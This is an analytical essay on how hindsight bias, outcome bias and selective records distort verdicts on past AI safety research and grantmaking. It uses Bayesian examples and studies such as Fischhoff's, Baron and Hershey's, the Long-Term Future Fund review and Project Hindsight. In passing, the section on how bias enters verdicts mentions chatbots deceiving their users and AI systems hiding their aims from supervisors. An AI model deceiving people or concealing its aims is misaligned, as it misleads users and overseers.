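Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three components. Suppose a researcher in 2018 gave a 30% chance that language models would dominate AI by 2026. The researcher shows memory distortion if they now remember having said 50%, inevitability if they believe the models had to win given how much text and computing power was available, and foreseeability if they believe they personally saw it coming. A person can show one of these without the others, although Roese and Vohs acknowledge that the evidence for separating them is still sparse.

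Memory distortion may be partly a by-product of useful learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 finding by Groß and colleagues that people who learned the true values of some objects then misremembered their own estimates for other objects of the same kind. They also got better at estimating new ones.

Past outcomes seem inevitable mainly because people explain them. Before an event, people can accept that many causes might combine to produce many different results. Afterward, they focus on the one result they know and look for its causes. The bias grows stronger as the explanation gets better, and even a surprising outcome can come to seem inevitable once someone has explained it well.

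Judgments of foreseeability also depend on what people would like to believe about themselves. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who controlled something that failed tend to say nobody could have seen the failure coming, whereas bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. If that holds in AI safety, a funder who turned down a direction that later proved important will tend to remember its importance as unforeseeable, while a critic who had no grants to give will tend to remember the rejection as an obvious mistake.

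### When the shift is reasonable

Fischhoff and Beyth recognised that learning an outcome can properly change a judgment about the past. They imagined an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone who has drawn two of each puts the chance of blue on the next draw at 50%. If the next ball is blue, they should now think the chance was somewhat higher, because the urn probably contains more blue balls than they had reason to expect.

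The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is reasonable in this way. Let *S* be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the evidence available at the time supported a hypothesis *H*. An evaluator who isn't sure of *S* can still calculate its expected value, *E(S)*, by multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding up the results. Hedden's claim is that this expectation should usually be higher once the evaluator learns that *H* is true:

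*E(S | H) > E(S)*

Evaluators rarely have all the evidence that people had at the time. For example, a long-serving railway employee knows things about a dangerous stretch of track that a jury's briefing leaves out. If a train derailed there, the evidence the jury lacks probably pointed towards danger.

Evaluators can also misjudge evidence even when they have all of it. Hedden imagines someone who is analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version of that step gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version is almost certainly right.

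The argument can be applied to a threat from AI. Suppose an evaluator reads what people knew in 2016 and can't tell whether it supported the threat at 0.6 or at 0.2. The evaluator thinks the two equally probable, and so expects 0.4. Then the threat appears. If threats supported at 0.6 appear 60% of the time, and threats supported at 0.2 appear 20% of the time, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the evidence was strong:

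*P(S = 0.6 | H) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75*

The expectation is now 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The outcome justifies a rise from 0.4 to 0.5, so only a rise beyond 0.5 is bias. If the threat had not appeared, the expectation should have fallen to about 0.33.

In general, the justified rise is the variance of *S* divided by its expected value, which here is 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1, so it depends on how unsure the evaluator was. An evaluator with better archives, who is torn between 0.45 and 0.35, also starts at 0.4 but should rise only to about 0.406. If both evaluators showed the average shift from Fischhoff's first experiment, 10.8 points, both would end at about 0.51. Almost all of that shift would be justified for the evaluator with poor archives, but almost all of it would be bias for the one with good archives.

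By this reasoning, the Gurkha experiment shows that people shift their estimates when they learn the outcome, but not that they shift them too far. If one treats the group averages as a single student's views, the rise from 33.8% to 57.2% is reasonable only if the student's uncertainty about what the passage supported had a standard deviation of about 28 points. That is a lot of uncertainty, but the students had only 150 words about an unfamiliar war.

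In *Only fools avoid hindsight bias*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst extends Hedden's argument to people's memories of their own opinions. People are often unsure how confident they were. If they trust their own judgment, learning that something happened is some evidence that they expected it. Dorst accepts that someone who is certain what they thought shouldn't revise their memory at all. Commenters objected that a person who stated a number has nothing left to estimate, because the number was the forecast. One compared revising the memory to seeing the answers to an exam and then claiming to have known them. The commenters are right about scoring, because an evaluator needs to check the forecast that people actually gave.

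The Nixon study's results are also hard to explain as reasonable guessing. People who had forgotten their forecasts, but had a fair idea of how good they were at forecasting, would guess too high for some of the events that happened and too low for others, and would be about right on average. The students instead remembered figures that were too high for all but their largest forecasts.

Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, replies to Hedden that psychologists often already recognise his points and design their studies accordingly, and that ample evidence of bias remains. Fischhoff and Beyth, for example, show this recognition with their urn.

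Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the first, people read about a farmer who houses her workers near a river and one year spends the flood-protection budget on their kitchens. Some read that the river then flooded and killed three people, and others that it stayed low. Those who read about the flood thought it had been more probable, and they blamed the farmer more. Kneer and Skoczeń found that the outcome made much less difference when the same people judged both versions, and concluded that the shift was a bias. I don't think this settles the matter, because someone who sees both endings knows that the risk was the same in both, and so should give the same answer twice even if Hedden is right. The Nixon study is better evidence of bias, because the students had written down their original figures.

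Hedden's argument also applies to only part of a research priority judgment. If a threat appears, the evidence for it was probably somewhat stronger than it looked. This is relevant to *T* but gives little information about *R*, the share of the threat that the research would have removed.

The absence of a catastrophe should change a reviewer's estimate of the earlier risk even less. Suppose the reviewer thinks the evidence in 2020 supported either a 1% or a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2026, and considers the two figures equally likely. If none occurs, the reviewer's average estimate should fall only from 3% to about 2.96%.

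### How the bias enters verdicts on safety research

The experiments were about wars, state visits and floods, but an evaluator of old safety research faces a similar task, usually with more material and a longer gap. Vague warnings are especially easy to misread. Suppose a researcher wrote in 2016 that advanced systems might learn to mislead their supervisors. An evaluator who has since read about chatbots deceiving their users may take this as a forecast of deceptive chatbots. But in 2016 the sentence could equally have described a cleaning robot that hides dirt from its camera, or a trading program that conceals its losses. If a reader at the time would have given a 50% chance that some system would do this within ten years, and a 20% chance that such a system would be a chatbot, the forecast about chatbots deserved a probability of 10%. An evaluator who credits the researcher with predicting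 deceptive chatbots is therefore crediting a more specific and less likely claim than the one the researcher made.

People also forget alternatives that were plausible at the time. Suppose a funder in 2016 saw four directions as equally promising, gave each a 25% chance of proving the most important, and split the money equally. One of them later proves the most important. An evaluator with the average shift Fischhoff found will put its earlier chance at about 36%, which leaves about 21% for each of the others. The funder then seems to have given the most promising direction no more money than the others, so a reasonable split looks negligent.

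Documents from the period can strengthen this impression. If four researchers each wrote to the funder urging a different direction, the evaluator will remember the letter about the one that succeeded. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." To judge whether that letter should have persuaded the funder, the evaluator has to read the other three.

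Outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result even when the result adds no information about the decision's quality, can make the verdict even harsher. It can also operate separately from hindsight bias. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch) found that people's opinion of the decision to hold the 2012 Games in London was independently affected by how successful they thought the Games had been and how foreseeable they thought that outcome was.

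Remembered forecasts need particular care. Critch wrote in 2020 that he had concluded in 2011 that deep learning would probably take off. He may well have, but his memory could have changed, since nine years is much longer than the gap in the Nixon study and deep learning had taken off in the meantime. A note or email from 2011 would be much better evidence. His retrospective scores for neglect in 2015 have a similar problem, because an area that had come to seem important by 2020 could easily look more neglected in 2015 than it had seemed at the time.

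Hindsight bias can also spread from one person to another. The dissertation *I knew it all along* found that authors with a stronger hindsight bias wrote more distorted accounts, and that reading such an account could increase the reader's own bias. A funder who asks five people whether a priority was sound may therefore get five answers based on the same retrospective account.

### What the remedies achieve

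*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025), a review of the research since 1975, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Fischhoff thinks that helping people to reconstruct how things looked at the time might do more.

A dated written forecast is the best protection against memory distortion, because nobody has to remember the figure. It protects much less against a sense of inevitability. In some of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, having people estimate the probability of harm before they learned the outcome reduced the distortion in their later judgments but didn't remove it. A written score can also be so vague that a later reader can decide it meant whatever came true, as with Critch's score of 8 for interpretability. An old forecast is therefore more useful if its author also wrote down what would count as a hit and which other outcomes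 seemed possible.

Another remedy, called considering the opposite, is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians read a patient's symptoms, learned the correct diagnosis and judged how probable it had been. Those who first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, though still some. Kneer and Skoczeń also got a partial improvement by having people imagine other outcomes.

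Roese and Vohs call this strategy consistently effective. Guilbault and colleagues had found earlier that studies that tried to reduce the bias didn't, as a group, show smaller effects than other studies. Both findings can be right if those studies included useful methods as well as useless ones such as warnings, but they are a reason not to expect too much from any single method.

Trying to think of too many alternative outcomes can make hindsight bias worse. People asked for ten ways things could have gone differently find it hard and take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three. An evaluator who thinks interpretability was always going to matter could write a paragraph on how robustness research might have mattered more, and another on how agent foundations might have.

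In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, the most effective remedy was to have an expert state what the probability of harm had been before the event. A court can sometimes find an expert on floods, but nobody can give an agreed figure for how probable an AI threat was in 2016. Forecasts that several people wrote down at the time could substitute for that figure. They show what informed people thought, though those people may all have misread the evidence.

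An outcome can't influence evaluators who don't know it. Legal scholars have therefore proposed keeping outcomes from jurors. Hedden thinks such measures may be a step in the wrong direction, because they withhold evidence that would make the verdict more accurate. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) takes a middle position, arguing that an outcome is useful evidence to the extent that one side's account of the facts makes it more probable than the other's does. She thinks a judge should weigh that usefulness against the prejudice the outcome may cause.

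Without the outcome, the evaluator torn between 0.6 and 0.2 does best to estimate 0.4, which is always off by 0.2, a squared error of 0.04. Learning the outcome and updating correctly would cut the average squared error to about 0.033. But an evaluator who overshoots the correct update by more than about 8 percentage points, whichever way the outcome went, does worse than one who never learned it. For the evaluator torn between 0.45 and 0.35, the limit is only about half a point. Hiding the outcome therefore makes most sense when the records are good, because the outcome then adds little and the evaluator can easily overreact to it. Hedden's objection is much stronger when the records are thin.

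People who work on AI can't forget that language models became dominant, but they could still review old grant proposals without knowing who wrote them, which ones were funded or what came of them. Before learning the results, the reviewers would write down how strongly the evidence supported each proposal and how unsure they were. Suppose a reviewer wrote "0.6 or 0.2, equally likely" and wanted to raise the estimate to 0.7 after learning that the proposal had succeeded. The organiser could point out that the success justifies only 0.5 and ask what the other 0.2 was based on.

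## When results are evidence of good judgment

Hindsight bias changes what a reviewer thinks the odds were, whereas outcome bias changes how they grade a decision even when everyone knows the odds.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

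Each student graded both versions, spaced apart in the same questionnaire, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version, and found a larger gap.

| Decision | Study | Grade after success | Grade after death |
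|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses surgery | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses surgery | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses surgery | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient chooses surgery | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Someone could defend these grades on the grounds that the physician had met the man and might have known he was a poor candidate for surgery, in which case his death is some evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey addressed this by also using gambles in which a fair roulette wheel decided the result and the person choosing knew nothing that the students didn't. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the choice to take the safe $200 lower if the gamble would have paid off (9.3) than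 if it wouldn't have (15.1).

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Most people in the replication thought that outcomes should count, so their grades may reflect a principle rather than a mistake. Only 44 clearly disagreed, and they still rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death.

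Another of the 1988 experiments is closer to a funder's problem of which advisers to keep. Students imagined a classmate choosing card decks for both of them, with $20 each for every red card. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mix. The classmate drew from the unknown deck, then switched to the half-red one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few reds, but not after a red one. A classmate who drew red both times had therefore made a worse decision than one who drew black both times, yet the students preferred the one who drew red. When the classmate drew red both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate drew black both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

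### When a result does count

Results are useful evidence when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a careful adviser's recommendations succeed and 10% of a careless one's do. A reviewer who thinks a recommendation is equally likely to have come from either adviser should put the chance that it came from the careful one at 75% if it succeeds and about 44% if it fails. If the reviewer then finds notes that show exactly how carefully the adviser worked, the result adds no further evidence. Hedden's defence of hindsight relies on the same kind of gap in the reviewer's knowledge.

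A result can also inform the next decision without changing the grade of the last one. A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to draw from it again, but it doesn't make the first draw a better decision. Likewise, a first success in an untested research area should make a funder more hopeful about the area, even if the original grant was a wild guess.

Philosophers disagree about whether results should also affect blame. In 1976 Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published papers on moral luck. Nagel compared a driver who neglects his brakes and kills a child with an equally negligent driver who happens to meet no child. People blame the first driver much more, although the two differ only in luck. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art, and argued that only success could justify the choice. A funder who moves money from malaria nets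 to speculative AI research takes a similar gamble.

Even if Williams is right, that doesn't make results a better guide to judgment. Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish people more for worse consequences, partly because it is usually hard to find out what those people knew. But someone choosing an adviser for next year's grants needs to know how well the adviser thinks, which a lucky result doesn't improve.

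### When most grants are meant to fail

A long series of decisions can reveal skill, because luck tends to even out. But the series has to be longer if success is rare, and some important funders of AI safety research deliberately choose work that is unlikely to succeed. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained why in 2016. Suppose one $1 million grant would certainly prevent 500 deaths, and another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Karnofsky considered them equally promising because both prevent 500 deaths on average. He was open to work more than 90% likely to fail if success would be valuable enough.

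He called this hits-based giving. His examples of hits include the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of research that led to the contraceptive pill. In an event transcript published by GiveWell (2017), he compared the approach to venture capital. A funder might make ten bets and be "totally fine" with nine having no impact, if the tenth made up for the rest.

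A few failures are very weak evidence about the judgment of a funder like this. If each grant has a 10% chance of success, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For a much worse funder, whose grants each have a 2% chance, it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 2.3, which would raise an undecided evaluator's probability that the funder has the lower success rate from 50% to 70%.

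Each further failure multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.9, or about 1.09. To reach a ratio of 20, the number of failures *n* has to satisfy

*n* ≥ ln 20 / ln(0.98 / 0.9) ≈ 35.2

So it takes 36 independent grants if they all fail. If one succeeds, it takes 56 in total, because a success is five times as likely at the higher rate and cancels out about 19 failures.

Successes are more informative than failures for the same reason. Two hits in ten grants are about 13 times as likely at the 10% rate as at the 2% rate. But an evaluator can only use this evidence if they can recognise a hit. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists the funder's biggest wins, which include global health grants that have saved over 100,000 lives. For AI, it lists having "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and supported people who went on to do field-defining work. One of the funder's early grants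 was $250,000 in 2019 for a student side project that became MATS, which now trains around 100 AI safety researchers at a time. The field has grown, but nobody knows how much that growth has reduced the risk of a catastrophe, so an evaluator can't yet count these grants as successes in reducing that risk.

Counting hits also ignores their size. A funder with a 2% hit rate whose hits save 1,000 lives each does twice as much good per grant as one with a 10% rate whose hits save 100.

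Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated statement of the approach, names several hits and some disappointments, such as malaria research that hasn't yet saved lives. It also reports that past performance predicts future results. That may well be true of frequent outcomes, such as a team finishing the studies it planned, but it is much harder to establish for rare hits. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count them and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

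Correctly predicting an extreme event may even indicate poor forecasting ability, as Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, and therefore to predict a rare event correctly.

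Suppose 4 of 100 research directions turn out to be breakthroughs. A careful forecaster predicts 2 breakthroughs and gets 1 right. An excitable forecaster predicts 40 and gets 3 right. If the two types are equally common, someone who correctly predicted a given breakthrough is three times as likely to be excitable as careful, even though 37 of the excitable forecaster's 40 predictions were wrong.

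The excitable forecaster could still be the better adviser for a hits-based funder. Following their advice means funding 38 more grants and getting two more breakthroughs, which is worthwhile if each breakthrough is worth more than the cost of 19 grants. Bad forecasts can lead to good grants when failures cost little, but not when failures do serious harm.

### Many grants on one worldview

Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, worth $157 million. That would probably be enough for the calculation above if the grants were independent, but grants based on one worldview tend to succeed or fail together. If a funder backs ten ways of detecting AI systems that hide their aims, and the real danger turns out to be conflict among many obedient systems, all ten grants may be useless however good the research was.

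Suppose the funder's worldview has a 20% chance of being right, and that each grant has a 50% chance of success if it is right and none if it is wrong. Each grant still has a 10% chance of success overall, but the probability that all ten fail is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.80, compared with 0.35 if the grants were independent. For a worse funder, whose worldview has only a 4% chance of being right, the probability is about 0.96. Ten failures are therefore about 1.2 times as likely for the worse funder as for the better one, and the ratio is still about 1.2 after 200 failures.

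Shared assumptions also make successes weaker evidence of good judgment. If the grants were independent, five hits in ten would favour the 10% rate over the 2% rate by about 2,000 to 1. If they all depend on one worldview, the ratio is only 5 to 1, because the funder was right once, about the worldview, and the other hits add almost no evidence.

Karnofsky's version of hits-based giving makes this correlation more likely. He wanted as few people as possible to set strategy, because he thought compromises among many people rarely lead to extraordinary successes. He also accepted some risk of intellectual "echo chambers", though he wanted staff to look for the best counter-arguments before deciding. This may be a good way to find hits, but it leaves an evaluator with fewer independent tests of the funder's judgment. In its 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving writes that it has no single theory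 of how to make AI go well and is spreading its bets. Spreading bets adds independent tests, but 200 grants based on five worldviews would still be closer to five tests than to 200.

### Paying for results afterwards

Some people would avoid much of this difficulty by paying for results. Under retroactive funding, a funder rewards the people behind a project after it has succeeded. Impact certificates turn this into a market. In *Impact Markets* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander gives the example of a plan to end malaria in Senegal that costs $1 million and would be worth $5 million. Investors pay the $1 million in exchange for certificates. If the plan works, a charitable foundation buys the certificates for up to $5 million, and if it fails, the investors lose their money.

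This is attractive because the foundation no longer has to predict which projects will succeed. Suppose each project costs $1 million, and the foundation can pick a winner 25% of the time while a good investor can do so 50% of the time. The foundation would spend an average of $4 million per success, and the investor would spend $2 million. Both are better off if the foundation pays the investor between $2 million and $4 million for each success.

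This works best when people can see what succeeded. Alexander's examples are penicillin, which obviously worked, and flying cars, which obviously didn't. He acknowledges that lobbying against pandemics is harder to price, because when it works, a pandemic "quietly fails to happen". AI safety research has the same problem. A foundation can verify that a safety method exists and that companies use it, but paying for that rewards adoption. Critch's case against preference learning was that its adoption could make the world more dangerous.

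A worse problem arises when a project can do harm. Suppose a project has even odds of producing a benefit of 10 or a harm of 30. Its expected value is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10

so nobody should start it. But if a funder pays 10 for success and charges nothing for harm, its author can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5

and will profit as long as the project costs less than 5. The harm could be 30 or 30 million without changing the author's calculation.

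Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt made this argument in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). They worried especially about risks such as AI, where a well-meant project can spread dangerous information, intensify competition between companies or bring powerful systems closer. The market can reward such a project even if nearly everyone thinks it is a bad idea, because the price of a certificate depends on how much the most generous future buyer would pay. A commenter on the post *being an individual alignment grantmaker* has worked on mechanisms for such markets but expects current designs to make the alignment problem worse on balance. AI progress consists largely of knowledge and software that everyone can use, which markets for public goods tend to reward.

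The most natural fix is for funders to pay no more than a project was worth in expectation when it began. The project above would then earn nothing. But the funder would have to estimate the original odds after learning that the project succeeded, and hindsight bias is likely to raise that estimate. This project would look worthwhile only if the funder misremembered its 50% chance of success as more than 75%. Fischhoff's average shift of 10.8 points is too small for that, but it would make a project with even odds of +10 and −12 appear to have an expected value of +1.4, when it was really −1.

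Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that every funder would follow the rule, since "buy impact that you like" is simpler and more appealing. If one funder ignores the rule, careful funders can't undo the incentive this creates. A crude version of the rule would let people start a safe project and make it risky later. The funder also has to assess risks in advance, which removes part of the reason for paying afterwards. Alexander thinks assessing risks is still easier than predicting which projects will succeed.

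Several commenters on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post proposed making authors pay for harm. One suggested that authors put down a deposit, which the funder destroys if the project turns out harmful. In the example, a deposit of more than 10 would make the project unprofitable, and a deposit of 30 would make the author's expected payoff equal the project's expected value of −10. But few researchers can put down large deposits, so this would also deter good projects with some risk, and no deposit would be large enough for a catastrophe.

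Another proposal was to make authors buy insurance against the harm. A fair premium here would be 15 (half of 30), more than the 5 the author expects to earn. Insurers, who have money at stake, would then make the prediction. But authors would have to buy the policy before starting, when few of them expect to sell certificates. An insurer couldn't pay for the end of the world either.

Short selling, or betting that a price will fall, doesn't help. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of ending well and its certificates would then sell for $1 million, they are worth $100,000 today. Someone who bets on a lower price because the project is harmful will lose money on average, because the price is based on what funders will pay, and funders won't deduct anything for the harm.

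The team building one of these markets replied that prize contests already exist and that anyone with money can reward work they like. They added that if a funder expects a tenth of its grants to succeed, paying only for successes would cut its work to a tenth. The reply about prizes is partly right. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt accept that an ordinary grant also needs only one enthusiastic funder, but they argue that paying afterwards makes the problem much worse because authors can also profit from lucky results.

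Ordinary grantmaking can have a milder form of the same fault. Coefficient Giving looks for people with strong track records, so a researcher's successes can lead to larger grants later. If the funder treats a harmful project like any other failure, the researcher gains from a good result but loses no more from a terrible one than from an ordinary failure. The funder tries to limit this danger by considering the worst plausible result before it makes a grant, when a lucky success can't make the risk look smaller than it was.

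## Which research and which predictions get counted

An evaluator can judge every decision they see fairly and still greatly overrate a funder's record, because they see only some of the decisions. Suppose a funder backs 100 research directions and 20 succeed, but people stop writing about 72 of the 80 failures. An evaluator who counts the 20 successes and the 8 remaining failures will find a success rate of 71%, when the true rate is 20%.

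The size of the distortion depends on how much easier it is to find a success than a failure:

*visible odds of success = true odds × (share of successes still visible / share of failures still visible)*

Here the true odds of success are 1 to 4. All the successes are visible but only a tenth of the failures are, so the ratio is 10 and the visible odds are 10 to 4. An evaluator who knew the ratio could divide the visible odds by it to recover the true odds, but usually nobody knows it. A large ratio can also build up from several small losses. If successes are only twice as likely as failures to survive each of three stages, the ratio is 8 and the visible success rate is 67%.

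### Where failures drop out

A research direction that no funder supports produces no results to judge. A researcher whose project fails often has nothing to publish, and people who later write about the field mention the projects they remember. The 2025 edition of a yearly survey of technical AI safety research includes about 700 of the more than 2,000 links gathered for it. By its own account, the survey mostly captures work that suits a paper. It also lists inactive agendas under the heading "Graveyard", which makes it more useful to an evaluator than a list of achievements.

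The names of research directions also change. The same survey divides interpretability into more than a dozen agendas, from reverse-engineering whole models to building lie detectors. Someone who urged funders in 2016 to support "interpretability" can now claim credit for whichever agenda works best. If 14 agendas each have an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 77%. Renaming can also hide a success, because an evaluator who looks for the results of preference learning under that name may miss much of the work on RLHF.

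The people available to judge the research are also a selected group. Suppose 100 researchers start work on a direction, and a few years later half of them think it was useful. If 10% of that half and 60% of the other half then leave the field, 65 people remain, and 69% of them think the direction was useful. An evaluator who interviews only people working on AI safety today will not hear from the researchers who left.

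Selection is most misleading when an evaluator compares funders who keep different records. Suppose one funder succeeds with 20% of its grants and publishes every result, while another succeeds with 10% but keeps no record of nine in ten failures. For every 100 grants, the second funder's record shows 10 successes and 9 failures, a success rate of 53%, so it appears more than twice as good as the first.

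### An evaluation with missing cases

The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, left an unusually good record of its early decisions. Its *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150 and gives the fund managers' reasons for them. Two years later, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) sorted 23 grants from that round and the November 2018 round by how they had turned out.

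| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| In line with expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Somewhat disappointing | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little information to tell | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He found this information mainly through brief searches of Google and two online forums. He left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

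Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did as well as expected or better. But that counts the six grants with very little information as failures. Excluding those six raises the share to 65%, and counting them as successes raises it to 74%.

| Treatment of the missing cases | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| Count the six grants with little information as failures | 48% | 41% |
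| Leave those six out | 65% | 63% |
| Count those six as successes | 74% | 76% |
| Count those six and the five excluded grants as failures | 39% | 33% |
| Count those six and the five excluded grants as successes | 79% | 81% |

At first Sempere was inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The 48% figure is therefore probably too low. The 65% figure is probably too high, since it would be right only if failed projects were as easy to find as successful ones. If failures were twice as likely as successes to be hard to find, the success rate for the 23 grants would be about 59%.

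The share of the money is even less certain than the share of the grants, because the grants with little information were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with about $30,000 for the other 17.

Sempere assessed every grant he covered but published only two of the assessments, as examples. He kept the rest private because a bad public review might hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. In the published assessments, he rated a grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, more successful than expected, and a grant to a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected. His reason for keeping the others private is a decent one, but it means readers can't see what a failed grant looked like.

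The fund's expectations are also hard to establish. The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the public explanation, so colleagues' doubts could easily go unrecorded. Some managers did record their own doubts. Oliver Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, then a PhD student working on how to limit an AI system's impact on its surroundings. Habryka admired how Turner worked but thought this kind of research was very unlikely to achieve much on the central problems of alignment. He relied partly on other researchers who were more hopeful. If the research later proved important, the grant would count as a success for the fund, even though Habryka had been wrong about the direction. To score judgments about research priorities, an evaluator has to separate bets on people from bets on research directions, which is impossible without notes like Habryka's.

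People also disagreed about what a good result would have been. Sempere put the success rate at 30–40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader felt that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The categories can't confirm either reading because they don't record how large each success was, and nearly all the value could have come from a single grant.

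### When the evaluator stops the clock

The recipients of these grants had at least two years to produce something. That is enough time to make a series of videos, but it may be much too short for anyone to find a use for a theory. Two American agencies showed in the 1960s how much a verdict on research can depend on the period an evaluator examines.

The US Department of Defense wanted to know which of its research had been useful. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a cargo aircraft. They identified technology that older equipment had lacked and traced it to 710 events, each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. They found very little evidence that recent basic research, done without a particular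 use in mind, had improved the weapons. In 61% of the events, the researchers were working towards a specific requirement of a system.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of basic research, responded to the project's early results with its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study followed the history of five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping molecules in a solid to study them). It found that all five originated in research with no practical mission, and that about 70% of the events in their histories were research of this kind.

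Project Hindsight mostly looked back no further than 1945, about 20 years, whereas some of the histories in TRACES began in the 1850s. According to TRACES, 70% of the research without a mission was done at least 20 years before the innovation appeared, compared with 38% of the research aimed at a particular use. A 20-year window would therefore have caught only 30% of the research without a mission and 62% of the research aimed at a use.

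One can use these figures to estimate how much the window mattered. If 70 of 100 events came from research without a mission and the other 30 are treated as aimed at a use, a 20-year window keeps 21 of the first group and about 19 of the second. The share of research without a mission then falls from 70% to about 53%, which is a large drop but still far from Project Hindsight's result.

The rest of the disagreement must have come from other choices. Project Hindsight studied military equipment and included work done while engineers were developing it, whereas TRACES studied civilian inventions and stopped when each one appeared, which left out the later engineering. The two studies also defined events differently, and an idea with no engineering application was less likely to count in Project Hindsight. The number of events in Project Hindsight was already declining towards the early end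 of its 20-year window, which suggests that a slightly longer window would have added few, but basic research could still have come in an earlier wave, as TRACES found.

Counting every event equally also made basic research look less valuable, because a simple count gives an advance behind all modern electronics no more weight than a small improvement to a torpedo. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that when basic research did contribute to a weapon, its value was comparatively great, and gave solid-state electronics and nuclear weapons as examples.

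The defence researchers tested whether their method gave consistent results by having two teams separately study the Mark 46 torpedo. One team investigated almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's. The two lists were also nearly the same in who had paid for the work and who had done it. This agreement suggests the teams were careful, but both used the same time window, so it doesn't show that the window was right.

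The final report stated that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from the project about the long-term value of undirected basic research, because many of the important events lay outside the period studied. It also acknowledged that the teams had studied only successes. Failures were hard even to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but yielded a great deal of useful technology. Industrial companies had better records than government laboratories and more reason to advertise their contributions, so the teams could trace industry's work more easily.

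Each agency found most value in the kind of research it existed to support, which may not be a coincidence. Each chose its own cases, period and definitions, and reasonable choices could have favoured its own work without its falsifying anything.

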